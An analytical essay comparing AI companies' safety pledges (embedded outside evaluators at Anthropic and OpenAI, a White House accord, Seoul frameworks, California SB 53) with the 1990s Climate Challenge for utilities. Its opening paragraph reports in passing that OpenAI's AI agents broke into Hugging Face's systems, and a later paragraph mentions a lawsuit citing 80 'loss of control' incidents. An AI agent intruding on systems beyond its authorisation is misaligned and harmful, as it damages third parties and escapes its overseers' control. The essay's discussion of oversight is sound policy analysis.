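In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it after the disclosure that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So OpenAI was a follower under heavy criticism, rather like Virginia Power, which environmental campaigners had criticized for staying out of the Climate Challenge.

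More than 100 researchers and other specialists soon set out what they would count as keeping such a promise, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full control over what they wrote and no other significant business with the company. They also wanted several organizations with different expertise, and openness about methods, findings and limits on access. Their letter linked to supportive posts by the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft and by Elon Musk, who controls xAI.

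#### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic acted first. On October 15, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI. The details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

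| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff, chosen to suit agreed questions |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

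OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon.

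OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the choice of partners and argued that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he concluded that the program does not meet Altman's pledge.

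The critics are right that the program falls short of what was promised. Most people would take "employee-like" to mean more than selected access and a list of approved contacts. But the program still involves much more than signing a pledge. METR, for instance, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run.

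Goodfire's role is less clearly independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contracting. If it is contracting, the work would be hard to reconcile with the forum's condition on other business.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, is at that level. Some experts also worry that both companies choose their own evaluators.

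The company that pledged first has so far come closer to keeping its promise than the one that followed, which has delivered something narrower. This fits the pattern in the Climate Challenge, but the comparison covers just two companies, only two or three months after they pledged. The evaluators' findings will be better evidence of their access than the announcements are. The reports discussed here describe embedded evaluators only at Anthropic and OpenAI, though other companies may have unannounced arrangements.

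#### The White House accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary one-page accord with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to set internal controls on their models, create a team to check that the controls work, and bring in independent outsiders. A committee of each company's board would review compliance.

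Most of the work was not yet due by early December. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced a timetable, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported:

- by December 31, 2026, form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place
- by January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards in place
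- by the same date, "aim to" have the board committee meet

It is too early to judge any of the six on these steps. Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead so far, because both link their outside evaluators to the accord. OpenAI said its assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

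A company that has made two overlapping promises can choose to be judged by the easier one. Utilities in the Climate Challenge had a similar advantage when they chose a commitment from the program's list.

All six companies signed the accord on the same day, so it has no late joiners yet. If Microsoft or Amazon signs in 2027, researchers could compare how soon after signing each company hired an auditor. The hiring dates would be easy to check, but they would not show whether the audits were any good.

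### How similar the conditions are to those of the Climate Challenge

The AI pledges share several of the conditions that made it easy for utilities to join the Climate Challenge without acting. The table compares the program with the Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed.

| Condition | Climate Challenge | Seoul commitments and frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Each utility chose its own | Each company sets its own thresholds |
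| Checks | The Department reviewed utilities' own reports | Mostly companies' own documents, with some outside evaluation |
| Penalties | None | None in the commitments, but some in later laws |
| Recognition | A ceremony with the vice president | An announcement at an international summit |
| Threat of regulation | A failed energy tax and talk of emission permits | Some laws already passed and others under discussion |
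| Measure of results | Tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour | No agreed measure |

Self-set targets may be an even bigger problem for AI. A utility that promised to return to its 1990 emissions had to meet a number that outsiders could calculate. Stelling and colleagues scored every AI company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without defining them, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies have broken their promises.

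#### Few companies, closely watched

A late joiner of the Climate Challenge could expect little attention, but AI companies that follow others into a pledge are often among the most closely watched in the world. OpenAI's evaluator program drew detailed criticism within two days of its announcement. Symbolic participation is riskier for a company under that scrutiny than it was for a small utility in 1997.

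Attention has not made every signer act, however. METR publicly lists the Seoul signers without frameworks, but exposure probably does less harm to companies whose customers and regulators are not tracking the Seoul commitments.

The comparison also includes only three early adopters and nine followers, too few to reliably separate any effect of timing from the effects of a company's wealth, models or leaders' opinions.

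#### No equivalent of the emission rate

Carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever power plant emits it, so researchers can compare utilities by tons emitted. AI safety has no such unit. A rater can count promises, and an evaluator can test a particular model, but two evaluators with different access will answer different questions. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic than Apollo does at OpenAI, Anthropic's models might be less safe, or METR might have had more access.

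Showing that participation is substantive would also require comparing companies that joined with companies that did not. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, never signed at Seoul and have published no frameworks. But SaferAI would score them zero for having no framework, whatever precautions they take.

#### Promises that have become duties

The Climate Challenge ended without any national limit on carbon dioxide from utilities, whereas AI companies already face legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. In the EU, companies can comply with parts of the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

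These laws make it harder to sign and do nothing, but they may also encourage vague promises. The California law holds a company to the framework it wrote, so a vague promise carries less legal risk than a precise one. The European code partly addresses this by requiring measurable levels of risk. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation of the California law. A $1 million fine is also probably small next to the cost of delaying an important model, so a company's reputation may still matter more than the fine.

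Further regulation is uncertain. The White House was considering whether to make its accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but Trump also described the arrangement as companies policing themselves. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". Such a lawsuit puts more pressure on a company than anything the Department of Energy could do to a utility that missed its target.

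The new laws also change what a late publication date means. A large developer that publishes its first framework in 2027 may be doing so because California requires it. Researchers who group that company with Meta or Cohere, which published their frameworks voluntarily, would be mixing legal compliance with voluntary participation.
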